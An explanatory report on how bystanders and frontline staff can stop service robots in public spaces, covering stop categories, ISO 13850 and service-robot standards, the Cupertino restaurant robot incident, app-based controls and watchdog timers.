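# Who can stop a robot in a public place? Emergency stops for bystanders and frontline staff

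## What does it take for a stranger to stop a robot?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a physical body, such as a wheeled robot that delivers food along pavements, a driverless car, or a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). Factories have used robots for decades, mostly behind fences and among workers who know how to halt them. The newer machines work on streets, in shops and on hospital wards, where most people nearby have had no training and many did not expect to meet a robot. If one of these machines runs into someone, the person best placed to stop it may be whoever is standing nearby. Whether that person can stop it depends partly on the machine's engineering and partly on what they notice, understand and dare to do.

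### Which machines, and how many of them

The machines in question are sidewalk delivery robots, robots that carry plates in restaurants or supplies in hospitals, floor cleaners, security patrol robots, driverless cars and humanoids. Most of these are on a MassRobotics list of robots already working among the public. MassRobotics, a robotics centre in Boston, held a workshop on the subject in September 2025 with officials, companies and standards bodies.

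It is harder to establish how common they are. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reprints a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, which put worldwide sales of professional service robots (robots for commercial work outside manufacturing) at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24% in a year. Strangers meet only some of these. Nearly half, 117,500, move goods, and the federation's *service robots see global growth boom*, which covers 2024 sales, gives indoor transport away from public traffic as the most important use in that group. Sales of robots that do meet the public were smaller in 2024, at more than 42,000 hospitality robots, mostly for guidance, information or telepresence, and more than 25,000 professional cleaning robots. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) in 2025, and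 these often still need a person to steer them remotely. All these figures come from samples of suppliers (238 for 2025) and are not scaled up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher. The federation also advises against comparing one year's report with another's.

Company counts of deployed robots can include machines that are not on the street. Serve Robotics (2026), an American delivery company, reports that it has deployed more than 2,000 robots across the United States. On an average day in the second quarter of 2026, 792 of its robots made deliveries, including indoor machines from a hospital robot maker it had bought. *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026) reports that the fleet covered 44 cities in 14 states by the end of March. In December, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's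 South Side* (2026) reported its arrival in neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents. The federation's release has no separate count for security robots and no count at all for driverless cars.

### The people around the machine

An operator is a person who runs the machine, knows its controls and has the right to use them. A remote operator watches or steers it from elsewhere over a network. Frontline staff are employees of the place where the machine works, such as waiters, guards or nurses, who are not robot technicians. They may or may not have been shown a few controls. A bystander is a person near the machine who does not operate it, did not choose to deal with it and has had no training on it.

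Researchers have several words for bystanders. In their work on delivery robots, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) contrast a robot's primary users, often its customers, with passers-by, bystanders and "incidentally copresent persons". Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces*, use the last term for pedestrians who "happen to be there". *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) defines such people as those with no prior intention of engaging with the robot.

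A customer who has ordered from a delivery robot has an app and perhaps a help line to call, but a pedestrian whose path the robot blocks never chose to deal with it and probably has neither. A passenger in a driverless car has chosen to deal with the machine and so is not a bystander, though the cyclist next to it is. MassRobotics concludes from the workshop that in public space the robot must adapt to people. In its summary, MassRobotics calls for robots that make their purpose, status and intent clear to untrained people, but it mentions intervention only by emergency personnel.

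A bystander needs a shutdown affordance, which is a feature of the machine or its surroundings that lets a person stop it and also shows that stopping it is possible. The red alarm handle beside a train door does both. A button behind a locked flap lets a technician stop the robot but doesn't show a passer-by that it can be stopped. A bright sticker with a telephone number is easy to notice, but the robot keeps going until somebody answers the call.

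### What "turning it off" can mean

People say "turn it off" for at least four different things, and each leaves the machine in a different condition.

| | What starts it | Power to the moving parts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pause | A command on a panel or in software | Stays on | A command to resume |
| Protective stop | The machine's own safety system, for example when a sensor detects a person too close | Depends on the design | A clear path, or a restart once the fault is gone |
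| Emergency stop | One human action, usually a push on a red button | Goes off, at once or after braking | A deliberate reset, then a separate start |
| Switching off | The main switch or a battery disconnect | Goes off, usually along with computers, sensors and radio | Starting the whole machine up again |

ISO's factory-robot standard, *Robotics* (2025), lists the emergency stop, protective stop and normal stop as separate functions. *Types of stop*, a manual page from MiR, a maker of wheeled transport robots, shows how they differ in daily use. A pause leaves every moving part under power. If a laser scanner detects something in the robot's path, the robot goes into a protective stop and resumes by itself two seconds after the obstacle has gone. The emergency button cuts power to all moving parts, and the robot stays stopped until someone releases the button and then presses a flashing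 restart button.

A stranger who steps in front of such a robot stops it and may well believe that the danger is over, but the robot starts moving again soon after the person gets out of the way. MiR also warns that its emergency buttons are not designed for frequent use and may fail if people press them too often, which is a limitation for any robot whose button the public can reach.

Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, a page from a maker of motor drives, distinguishes the emergency stop, which deals with dangerous movement, from "emergency off", which disconnects the electrical supply to protect people from electricity. Cutting all power to a mobile robot is likely to disable its cameras and radio link too, so a remote operator can't see the person who needs help.

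The emergency stop has the strictest definition of the four. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard, defines it as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard. It must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of trapped people. The designer must also ensure that a person can decide to press the button without having to consider the effects. Under the standard, an emergency stop can supplement guards and sensors but cannot replace them.

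Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, has three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out in a few lines:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once. Pull the plug on a desk fan and this is what happens: the blades run on for a few seconds, and nothing controls them while they do.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, like a gym treadmill that slows its belt to a standstill before the motor goes dead.
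- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on. A self-balancing scooter standing still under its rider is an example, since its motors have to keep correcting to hold it upright.

Kollmorgen gives categories 0 and 1 as the options for an emergency stop. *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for stopping in the event of danger. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a fault in the controls can still move them. But the scooter tips over without power, and a two-legged humanoid may also fall, possibly onto the person who needed the stop.

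A machine can stop and still be dangerous. A safe state is one in which the stopped machine does no further harm, and it depends on where the machine is as well as how it works. A delivery robot is in a safe state if it stops on a wide pavement, but not if it stops on a tram track. A driverless car that has stopped with a wheel on somebody's leg is not in a safe state either. ISO requires an emergency stop to end hazardous movement without creating additional hazards or needing further intervention. A designer can guarantee this far more easily for a press bolted to a factory floor than for a machine that may be anywhere in a city when someone presses the button.

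Resetting a stop means deliberately releasing it so that the machine can start again. Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop holds until a person resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not set the machine moving. A stranger can therefore press the button, let go and help whoever is hurt. A pause doesn't give the same assurance if a remote operator can lift it from a screen without seeing whether anyone is under the wheels.

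### Five conditions, and a foot under a cleaning robot

For a bystander to stop a machine in an emergency, five things have to go right:

1. **The person notices the hazard.** A slow, quiet robot gives little warning, and its own body may hide the victim.
2. **The person knows that a stop exists.** Passengers expect an alarm handle on a train because they have seen one on every train they have taken. Few people have that kind of history with robots.
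3. **The person finds the control and recognises it.** Here the control's legibility matters, that is, how easily an untrained person can tell what it does and how to use it.
4. **The person is able and willing to use it.** Ability includes reach, strength and access: an app-only control, at issue in an incident at a restaurant in Cupertino, California, shuts out anyone without the paired phone or tablet. Willingness can fail through fear of injury, or of blame for breaking something expensive.
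5. **The machine halts without causing new harm.**

An invented case shows how these depend on one another. A cleaning robot the size of a washing machine is scrubbing a supermarket aisle when it turns too tightly and pins a shopper's foot against the base of a shelf. Its scanner scans above shoe height, so it doesn't trigger a protective stop, and the wheels keep pushing. The robot has a working red emergency button on its back.

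The shopper whose foot is caught under the cleaning robot shouts. A man in the next aisle takes it for a quarrel and walks on. A woman sees the foot and pulls at the robot with both hands, because it doesn't occur to her that it has a stop button. A shop assistant remembers from a briefing months ago that it has one, but looks for it on the front, where the touchscreen is, and ends up in a menu of cleaning programmes. A teenager sees the button but doesn't press it, because it seems meant for staff and the machine looks expensive. Finally somebody presses it. This cuts the power and locks the wheels, leaving the robot on the shopper's foot. The shopper stays trapped until someone finds a lever that releases the brakes or enough people arrive to lift the machine. The ISO clause about trapped people is meant for situations like this.

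The same dependence can be written as a product. Let p₁ be the chance that a person nearby notices the hazard, p₂ the chance that someone who has noticed it knows that a stop exists, and so on, each figure assuming that the earlier conditions have held. The chance of a successful stop is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If every factor is 0.9, P is about 0.59. If p₃ is only 0.3, because most people fail to find or recognise the control, P drops to about 0.20, and improving the other four factors cannot raise it above 0.3. These values are only illustrations, and the product leaves out time. That is a serious omission in the supermarket case, because the wheels keep pushing on the foot while someone searches for the control. A crowd improves the odds somewhat, because only one person needs to get through the first four steps, but it doesn't help if the brakes lock with the foot still under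 the machine.

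## Whom do the safety standards expect to press the button?

ISO sorts its machinery-safety standards into three types. Type-A standards set out basic concepts such as risk assessment, type-B standards deal with one safety feature across many machines, and type-C standards deal with one kind of machine. The emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, is a type-B standard. If a type-C standard differs from it, the type-C standard takes precedence, so the button on a service robot follows ISO 13850 unless the service-robot standard sets a different requirement. ISO 13850 applies to all machines except those that people hold or operate by hand and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The current edition dates from 2015, and ISO has had it under periodic review since October 2025.

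### The button, and what happens after the push

An emergency stop must work with a single human action, so a command two menus deep on a touchscreen doesn't qualify. No start command may affect the stopped parts until a person resets the stop.

An emergency stop must be available at all times, but some devices that look like emergency stops are not. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), a guidance document on EU machinery law, describes a "flap stop" on small machines such as bench drills. A yellow flap with a red mushroom-shaped button covers the ordinary start and stop switches, and pushing the red button presses the stop switch underneath. The guidance doesn't accept this as an emergency stop, because a worker can leave the flap open, and then the red button does nothing.

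IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide that quotes the standard's clauses, specifies red for the part of an emergency stop that a person pushes and yellow for any background, where practicable. Neither should carry text or symbols. IDEC explains that factories employ people who read different languages, and someone who meets a word they can't read may hesitate. Even a readable word takes longer to act on than a colour. Arrows that show how to release the button must not stand out, because a worker in a hurry may try to follow them instead of pushing.

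The colour code works if people have already learned that red on yellow means emergency stop. Factory workers see the combination every day. For marking which part of a machine a button stops, a note in ISO 13850 recommends a pictogram or an obvious location, so that nobody needs instructions or prior knowledge. The colour code itself requires prior knowledge, though that knowledge is fairly common. The code also limits how else manufacturers may use red. *What colour must an area stop pushbutton be?*, from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives black, grey or white as the preferred colours for a button that merely stops an area of a plant, and rules out the emergency colours.

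Once pressed, the button latches (stays in) until someone deliberately releases it. The machine's instructions must tell users to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the button before releasing it, but a passer-by has not read them. The usual button releases with a twist or a pull. ISO discourages the kind that needs a key, because a key left in the button can injure the hand of the next person who strikes it. IDEC points out that the standard does not require protection against an unintended reset, and offers padlocks as a remedy, so that each worker who enters the danger zone can lock the pressed button with their own. A shopper kneeling beside a robot has no padlock, and relies on the rule that releasing the button must not by itself start the machine.

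The electronics behind the button must also reach a minimum reliability, which IDEC gives as performance level c or safety integrity level 1. These are grades on two scales for how rarely a safety circuit fails dangerously. Level c allows fewer than three dangerous failures in a million hours, or roughly one in 38 years of continuous operation. The standard has no matching figure for the person pressing the button. Of the five factors multiplied in the supermarket example, the reliability grade covers part of p₅, the chance that the machine halts safely. The other four depend on people, and nobody has to measure them.

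An emergency stop must complement other protection, never replace it, because a device that relies on a person to react "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard", according to the American standard ANSI B11.19, quoted in Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* The European Commission does not count pressure mats, light curtains or laser scanners as emergency stops, so a robot with such sensors may still need a button.

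### "The operator and others"

The placement clause comes closest to naming who should be able to press the button. A designer must put an emergency stop at each operator control station, unless the risk assessment shows it is unnecessary there, and anywhere else the assessment calls for one. Examples include entrances, exits and every place where people are meant to interact with the machine. The devices must be accessible to "the operator and others who could need to actuate them", wording that both In Compliance Magazine and IDEC quote from the clause.

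"Others" could include a pedestrian. The phrase isn't limited to employees, and a manufacturer that sends a robot down a busy pavement can foresee that a stranger may need the button. But under the clause, the manufacturer decides this through its own risk assessment. If it expects a remote operator to handle every emergency, it may conclude that no stranger could need the button.

Some evidence suggests that safety specialists read the clause broadly, at least indoors. *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers (IFA), suggests that people should be able to recognise an illuminated fixed stop button from up to 5 metres away. For a button on a handheld control unit, 1 metre is enough, because that button is mainly for the operator and not for "further, uninvolved persons".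 The handheld button only supplements the fixed ones, which the machine needs anyway. On this reading, designers should consider people who have nothing to do with the machine when they place the fixed button. However, the IFA was writing about industrial workplaces, where an uninvolved person is usually a colleague from the next production line.

Two other placement rules are a poor fit for the street. The first is that a hand-operated button should sit between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. A robot half a metre tall can't meet that without a mast, and many wheelchair users and small children can't reach the upper end of the range. The second is that designers should prevent accidental presses mainly through the button's location, and one suggested precaution is to keep it away from places with heavy foot traffic. A factory can put the button round the corner from the main aisle, but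 a delivery robot carries its button into the crowd, where making it easier for a stranger to reach also makes it easier to knock. ISO allows a protective collar only where other measures are impracticable, and the collar must not get in the way of a deliberate push.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats an escalator's red button as the simplest form of stop, because anyone can recognise the hazard and nobody needs permission to press. ISO 13850 partly supports this kind of use with its rule that a person should not have to weigh the effects before pressing. The rule suits strangers best, since they have no means of weighing the effects. However, the standard does not plainly state that everyone present may use the button.

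### Choosing how the machine stops

The designer still has to decide how pressing the button affects the power. For an emergency stop, the choice between category 0 (power off at once) and category 1 (braking first) depends on the risk assessment under ISO. Under the electrical standard IEC 60204-1, as paraphrased in JVL's motor manual *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, the designer provides category 0, 1 or 2 for stop functions in general, according to the risk assessment and what the machine needs in order to function.

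The designer considers whether the machine would coast after losing power, whether an arm would sag or drop its load, and whether a brake would close by itself. If cutting the power immediately (a category 0 stop) would bring everything to rest quickly, that option is attractive because it doesn't depend on motors or software working properly during the stop. If the machine would coast or drop its load, a controlled stop is likely to be safer.

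Take an invented wheeled robot that moves at v = 1.5 metres per second and slows at a constant rate a. Its stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a.

If the motors lose power and only friction slows the robot, at 0.5 m/s², it rolls another 2.25 metres. If the motors brake it at 2.5 m/s² before the power goes off, as in a Category 1 stop, it needs 0.45 metres, which is clearly better for anyone in front of the robot. But a mechanical brake that closes when the power fails could stop the robot in the same distance or less, and would still work after a motor fault. Brakes can also hold a wheel on someone's foot, as in the supermarket.

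ISO 13850 requires a stop "in an appropriate manner", which can mean a chosen rate of deceleration or a set shutdown sequence. It also allows for auxiliary equipment that may have to keep running, such as brakes or the magnets that hold a workpiece. The emergency function may even reverse a movement if that reduces the harm, although the standard gives no rules for doing so. A designer who knows the site can plan the right sequence.

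### Robot arms among trained workers

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are industrial arms that share space with workers, often without a fence. Of the robots in a factory, they are the most similar to a robot in a public place. The standard that governs them, ISO 10218, was updated in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete installation. ISO limits the first part to industrial environments and excludes service robots. A separate ISO draft on requirements common to industrial and service robots defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access. Under the same draft, service robots can be for people of any age or ability.

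Within that workplace, the stop controls are close to the workers. A worker programs the arm from a handheld panel called a teach pendant, and ISO 10218 calls for an emergency stop on it. The pendant also has an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while the worker holds it in the middle position. If the worker lets go or clenches their hand in fright, the arm stops. This protects a worker who panics, but only while a trained person is holding the device.

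A working cobot has much the same arrangement. Doosan Robotics' *Emergency Stop*, a page from an arm maker's manual, places the button at the top right of the pendant. By default, pressing it brings the arm to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Customers can add buttons if their risk assessment calls for them, and the manual repeats that the button is only a complementary measure.

Most of the protection comes from limits on what the arm does near a person. The 2025 edition took these limits from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that described two main approaches for an arm that moves while people are near. In the first, the arm may touch a person, but only with force below the pain threshold. In the second, sensors track the distance between the person and the arm and stop the arm before it touches them.

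Force limits differ by body part. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a German research institute's safety guide for humanoids, quotes three limits from ISO 10218-2:2025 for a collision that doesn't leave the person clamped: 220 newtons at the abdomen, 280 at the hand and fingers, and 440 at the thigh and knee. ISO/TS 15066 set the same limits by doubling its limits for clamping, so the force on a person who stays pinned should be no more than half as high.

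Speed has a large effect on these forces. Fraunhofer IPA measured the force of a downward hand strike by the Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid. When the hand took 0.7 seconds to travel about 30 centimetres, the impact averaged about 190 newtons, which is below all three limits. At twice the speed it reached about 500 newtons, above all of them. An emergency button could hardly have changed either blow. Even a person with a hand already over the button would need a good part of those 0.7 seconds to see the movement and react, and someone two steps away could not reach it in time. The button helps when the harm continues after the first contact, because the machine keeps pushing, drags the person along or strikes again.

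The distance method leaves human reaction out of the stop altogether. In ISO/TS 15066, the arm must keep at least the distance

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

from the person. S_h is how far the person can walk before the arm has stopped, S_r how far the arm moves while its controls react, and S_s how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor notices it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the arm are. Suppose that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, with 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly. Then S_h is 0.64 metres, S_r is 0.10 and S_s is 0.15, so the arm has to begin its stop at 0.89 metres plus the allowances. None of the terms stands for the time someone takes to find a button.

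These methods protect people better than a button does, and a public robot should have them too, but their numerical limits depend on assumptions about who is present. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 drew on tests of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, and the sample included no children or frail people. In a factory, the installer also knows the site, and can measure the forces at each point where the arm might hit somebody, find out which body parts are at that height, and reassess the cell when the layout changes. Fraunhofer IPA advises companies to do much of this for humanoids and to train everyone in the robot's surroundings about the risks. It also recommends that everybody be able to reach a means of stopping the robot in an emergency. A factory can follow both recommendations, but a city can't train its pedestrians, so a stop within their reach would have to work for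 people who haven't had that training.

### Mobile robots indoors

Warehouse robots have their own standards, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks and ANSI R15.08 for industrial mobile robots in the United States. Both are meant for industrial sites, where most people on foot are employees. According to Fraunhofer IPA's comparison of standards, ISO 3691-4 has rules on emergency stopping, loads during a stop and clearances around the vehicle, while R15.08 covers the worst-case stopping distance and a "safe condition" after a loss of power. These subjects matter for delivery robots too, but clearance rules depend on somebody controlling the floor plan. A warehouse manager can keep half a metre free beside a route, but nobody can do that on a crowded pavement.

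UL 3300, an American and Canadian product-safety standard, applies more directly to the robots that strangers meet. It covers robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment, including shop-guide and restaurant robots. A reachable stop is more valuable on these robots because they routinely deal with customers, many of whom have had no instruction. But a standard can also address the risk by requiring the robot to be light, slow and weak, and for a small guide robot that may be enough.

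The international standard for this field is ISO 13482. The edition in force, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types of personal care robot that may touch people: those that fetch and carry, those that support a person's body and those that carry people. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots and anything faster than 20 km/h.

### Does ISO 13482 protect pedestrians?

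*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, a gap analysis from 2021, argues that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders because it implicitly treats the hazards of public spaces as the same as those of homes and offices. Public spaces differ because they have crowds, people in them follow social norms, including norms about how close to come to another person, and some people misbehave towards robots. The analysis proposes either adding the missing requirements to ISO 13482 or writing a new standard for public spaces.

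In a crowd, people may block the stop button from view, and a robot that halts suddenly may trip the person behind it. Social norms may keep a stranger from touching someone else's machine. People who misbehave by stopping the robot needlessly give the manufacturer a reason to hide the button or leave it out.

I think the gap analysis has the stronger practical argument, at least for certification, because a written requirement gives an outside inspector something to test, such as whether people can reach the stop from either side of the robot. A defender of the standard could reply that manufacturers must already assess the risks of the actual application, which in a railway station includes the crowd, whether or not a clause mentions it. That reply has some force, but pedestrians' protection would then depend on how thoroughly one company imagines a station.

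A revised edition is in preparation, but it addresses the criticism only in part. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The 2024 draft has a wider scope than the edition it will replace. It covers service robots in both personal and professional use, which suits a robot that carries plates in a restaurant better than the label "personal care" does. The ISO draft's list of main changes includes a new structure, cybersecurity, lifts and wearable robots, and the removal of the clauses on robots that carry people, but it does not mention pedestrians, crowds or misbehaviour.

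Some of the draft's clause headings are relevant to bystanders. They cover people's awareness of robots, showing the robot's status, stopping, and moving a robot in an emergency, which is what the shopper with the trapped foot needed. Another heading covers protection against unauthorised use. Manufacturers need to interpret that one carefully, because a lock that prevents strangers from driving the robot must still let them stop it. We can't tell from the headings whether a stranger will be able to reach a button. The draft cites ISO 13850 among its normative references, so the question of who the "others" are applies here too.

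Two of the machinery standards that the draft relies on contain figures for how fast people approach a machine and for their body dimensions. According to a footnote in the draft, manufacturers must consider whether those figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This is better than applying factory figures without checking them, but the footnote covers only intended users, which leaves out a child who happens to be walking past.

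The draft also has no requirements for robots in road traffic, and other standards cover delivery robots, driverless industrial trucks and many cleaning robots. The supermarket's scrubber would probably fall under one of those standards.

### A separate standard for delivery robots

For delivery robots, standards bodies have in effect taken the gap analysis's other route and begun a dedicated standard for these "autonomous cargo e-transporters", IEC 63281-2-2. IEC's *Safety requirements and test methods for autonomous cargo e-transporters* (2025) covers public roads and public spaces such as shopping malls and airports, within operating conditions that the manufacturer specifies. Unlike the earlier standards, it therefore allows for the presence of strangers from the start.

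Work on a Japanese proposal began in 2022. The project record, IEC's *E-Transporters*, shows that the text was approved for registration as a final draft in May 2025. A year later, the final vote was still expected to begin soon, according to ロボットデリバリー協会's *活動報告*, a progress report from Japan's robot delivery association with figures up to May 2026. The listing for the European version, IEC's *E-transporters* (2025), gave 18 August 2026 as the publication date. Although the scope includes malls and pavements, the standard may not require a button for the people there, because it could rely on sensors and a remote operator instead.

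The table sets the standards side by side. "Unclear" means that the published scope and headings do not settle the point.

| Standard | Setting | Assumed user | Stop within a bystander's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Almost all machines | The operator and "others" who could need the stop | Only if the risk assessment counts bystanders among the "others" |
| IEC 60204-1 | Electrical equipment of machines | The machine's operator | No separate rule; stop functions follow the risk assessment |
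| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial workplaces | Trained workers | No; the public is outside its setting |
| ISO 3691-4 | Industrial sites with driverless trucks | Employees | No; written for workplaces |
| ANSI R15.08 | Industrial sites with mobile robots | Employees | No; written for workplaces |
| UL 3300 | Homes and commercial premises | Customers and staff, often untrained | Unclear |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care, mainly in homes and offices | The person the robot serves | No requirements for bystanders, according to the 2021 gap analysis |
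| ISO 13482, revised draft | Personal and professional services, outside road traffic | Intended users, including children and elderly people | Unclear |
| IEC 63281-2-2, draft | Public roads, malls and airports | No driver on board; strangers nearby | Unclear |

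## What happens when the stop control is on a phone or at a remote desk?

In March 2026, a video from a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, spread online. It shows a humanoid robot in an apron dancing beside a diner's table while three employees struggle to hold it. They had noticed the hazard but seem to have had no quick way to stop the robot.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

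KTVU's local television report *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes the two-minute video. The robot waves its arms and kicks its legs while customers laugh and film it. Then its hands start slapping the table, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tries to pull it away and can't. Two more come to help, but the robot keeps marching on the spot while all three hold it. It freezes mid-dance after staff deactivate it.

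Futurism's *Smashing Plates* describes one of the three holding the robot by the scruff of its neck while she looked through a phone, presumably for the controls in its app. All three occasionally had to duck to avoid its hands. SFist's *Viral video of dancing robot going nuts in restaurant was from Cupertino* (2026) also says an employee repeatedly tried to shut the robot off through an app, and Kotaku reports that the staff got it to stop after a few minutes of struggling and "tinkering with an app on a phone". The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* instead calls the device a remote control. Most of the reports say it was a phone, but several of them describe the same video, so they aren't independent evidence.

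There are two accounts of the cause. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that an employee told The Mercury News someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance than the usual one. *Restaurant Re-Deploys Robot After Dishware-Smashing Freakout* (Landymore) quotes the employee as saying that someone "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), from ABC7 News, a media partner of The Mercury News, also reports that employees blamed human error.

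Haidilao told NBC News, in a statement quoted by SFist, that the robot was part of a pilot and that staff had brought it closer to a table "at a guest's request", where the limited space affected its movement. The statement does not mention a wrong button. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) adds that Haidilao described the robot as "not malfunctioning or out of control" and its movements as preprogrammed.

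Both accounts can be true, since a guest may have wanted the robot nearer and an employee may then have picked the wrong dance. Neither account involves a software fault, though KTVU left that possibility open. If the company is right that the robot was only carrying out its programme, a system that looks for faults would have found none. Unless sensors detected the table or the people, the dance would continue until it finished or somebody stopped it.

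The damage seems to have been slight. According to Ngo, the employee mentioned a few spilled sauces, while Futurism reports smashed plates. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists broken dishware and a risk of burns and blunt-force injuries. AI generated that summary, so it is weak evidence about the plates, but burns are a reasonable worry at a restaurant where broth boils on the table.

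The robot's model and whether it had a physical stop matter more, but neither has been confirmed. The Daily Beast illustrated its story with an Agibot humanoid photographed in Shanghai, which doesn't identify the robot in Cupertino. In the opinion piece *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran notes that nobody has established whether the robot had an emergency stop, and argues against leaving the stop on one employee's handset. If the robot had a button, the staff didn't know about it or couldn't reach it, and a short briefing might have helped. If it had none, this was app-only control, in which people on the spot can stop the machine only through software on a paired phone or tablet. A briefing would then have done little for an employee who wasn't carrying the phone.

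People elsewhere have also used their hands to control humanoids. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a Unitree G1 that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator grabbed it to keep it from tipping over, and its thrashing limbs struck him in the nose as it hit the ground. TechSpot reports that police in Macau escorted a robot away. Grabbing a robot requires no app or training, but it puts a person within reach of its limbs.

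### Six steps between the phone and the motors

Suppose that a waiter has a stop control on a phone, and the phone is in a pocket. Before the robot stops, six things have to happen, and any of them can fail:

1. Unlock the phone. Wet or greasy fingers can defeat a fingerprint reader, and the battery may be flat.
2. Open the app. The waiter has to find it among dozens of others, and it may demand a password or an update before it shows any controls.
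3. Pair with the robot. The phone may have dropped its connection while it was in the pocket, or a colleague's phone may hold the only one.
4. Authorise the command. The robot's software may accept orders only from a particular account or device.
5. Transmit it. Walls, crowds and a busy wireless network can delay the message or block it.
6. Execute it. The computer that receives the message has to pass it on to the part that drives the motors, and that part has to obey.

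A mushroom button on the robot's body removes the first five steps and doesn't depend on a charged phone, though it has its own weaknesses.

Several of these problems have occurred in practice. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two robotic trash barrels that moved around plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn for 20 hours in all. Two hidden researchers drove them with gamepads, but people in the plazas assumed that the robots steered themselves.

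Pairing each controller with one robot becomes a hazard when the robots look alike. Bu and colleagues advise labelling each gamepad as well as each robot, so that the operator can tell which robot has failed without walking up to it. The same problem arises in a restaurant with two identical robots and two identical tablets, where an employee who picks up the wrong tablet will stop the robot that was working properly.

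Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, is a clear example of how authorisation works. DroneDeploy, whose software automates Spot's work, explains that the robot accepts many commands only from the program that holds its "lease", a temporary right of control. A second program can take the lease by force. This rule prevents two people from steering the robot in opposite directions. If it also applied to stopping, a waiter would have to take control of the robot before stopping it, so a stop command needs a separate route that doesn't depend on who is driving.

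During transmission, a stop command can get stuck behind older messages if the robot processes them in order. For example, if 20 movement commands are waiting and the robot handles 10 per second (invented figures), it will follow old instructions for two more seconds before it reaches the stop command. Bu and colleagues suggest that it may be better to discard old commands, prioritize new ones, and choose the queue length carefully.

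The most serious failure they report came at the last step, where the circuit board that controlled the motors kept executing the last command it had received. In early testing, a robot could drive out of wireless range just before the stop command reached it, and keep going. Pressing "stop" again would have had no effect, and neither would any change to the software on the researchers' side, because their messages were no longer reaching the robot.

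### Stopping when the signal disappears

The remedy was a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller itself. The operator's system had to keep sending messages, even if only to command zero speed. If none arrived for one second, the watchdog shut down the motors, whatever the last command had been. Restarting them took a deliberate step, and Bu and colleagues recommend keeping a small program at hand to do it.

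Messages used in this way form a heartbeat signal. The sender repeats the signal at short intervals, and the machine stops if it no longer receives it. A broken link therefore stops the machine, whereas with an ordinary wireless stop it would prevent the stop command from arriving.

The machine still travels during the wait. If a robot moves at speed v, the watchdog waits for T seconds and the robot then slows at a constant rate a, the distance it covers after the last message is

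d = vT + v² / 2a.

The invented wheeled robot from the discussion of stop categories moves at 1.5 metres per second, so with a one-second watchdog it travels 1.5 metres before it begins to stop. The total distance is 3.75 metres if it then coasts to a halt, or 1.95 metres if it brakes.

A shorter wait would reduce both totals, but it would also stop the robot whenever the network briefly lost messages. Suppose the sender transmits ten messages a second and the network loses one in ten at random. A watchdog that acts after three missing messages in a row, about 0.3 seconds, would stop the robot needlessly about 32 times an hour. One that waits for ten, about a second, would do so roughly once in 35 years. Real networks lose messages in bursts, for instance when a robot goes behind a lift shaft, so needless stops would be far more frequent than once in 35 years. Still, the comparison shows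 why a designer might accept a one-second delay.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, written for programmers who build software for its Spot robot, describes a commercial version. One or more devices outside the robot, such as the tablet that steers it, register as "endpoints" and must keep checking in. If an endpoint misses a check-in, or checks in but refuses the robot permission to operate, the robot turns off motor power, according to the company's *Robot Services*.

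An endpoint's setting determines how the robot stops. CUT removes power from the motors immediately, which makes the robot drop. With SETTLE_THEN_CUT, the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power is cut, and the company encourages programmers to prefer this setting where possible. The two settings resemble stop categories 0 and 1 in the electrical standard.

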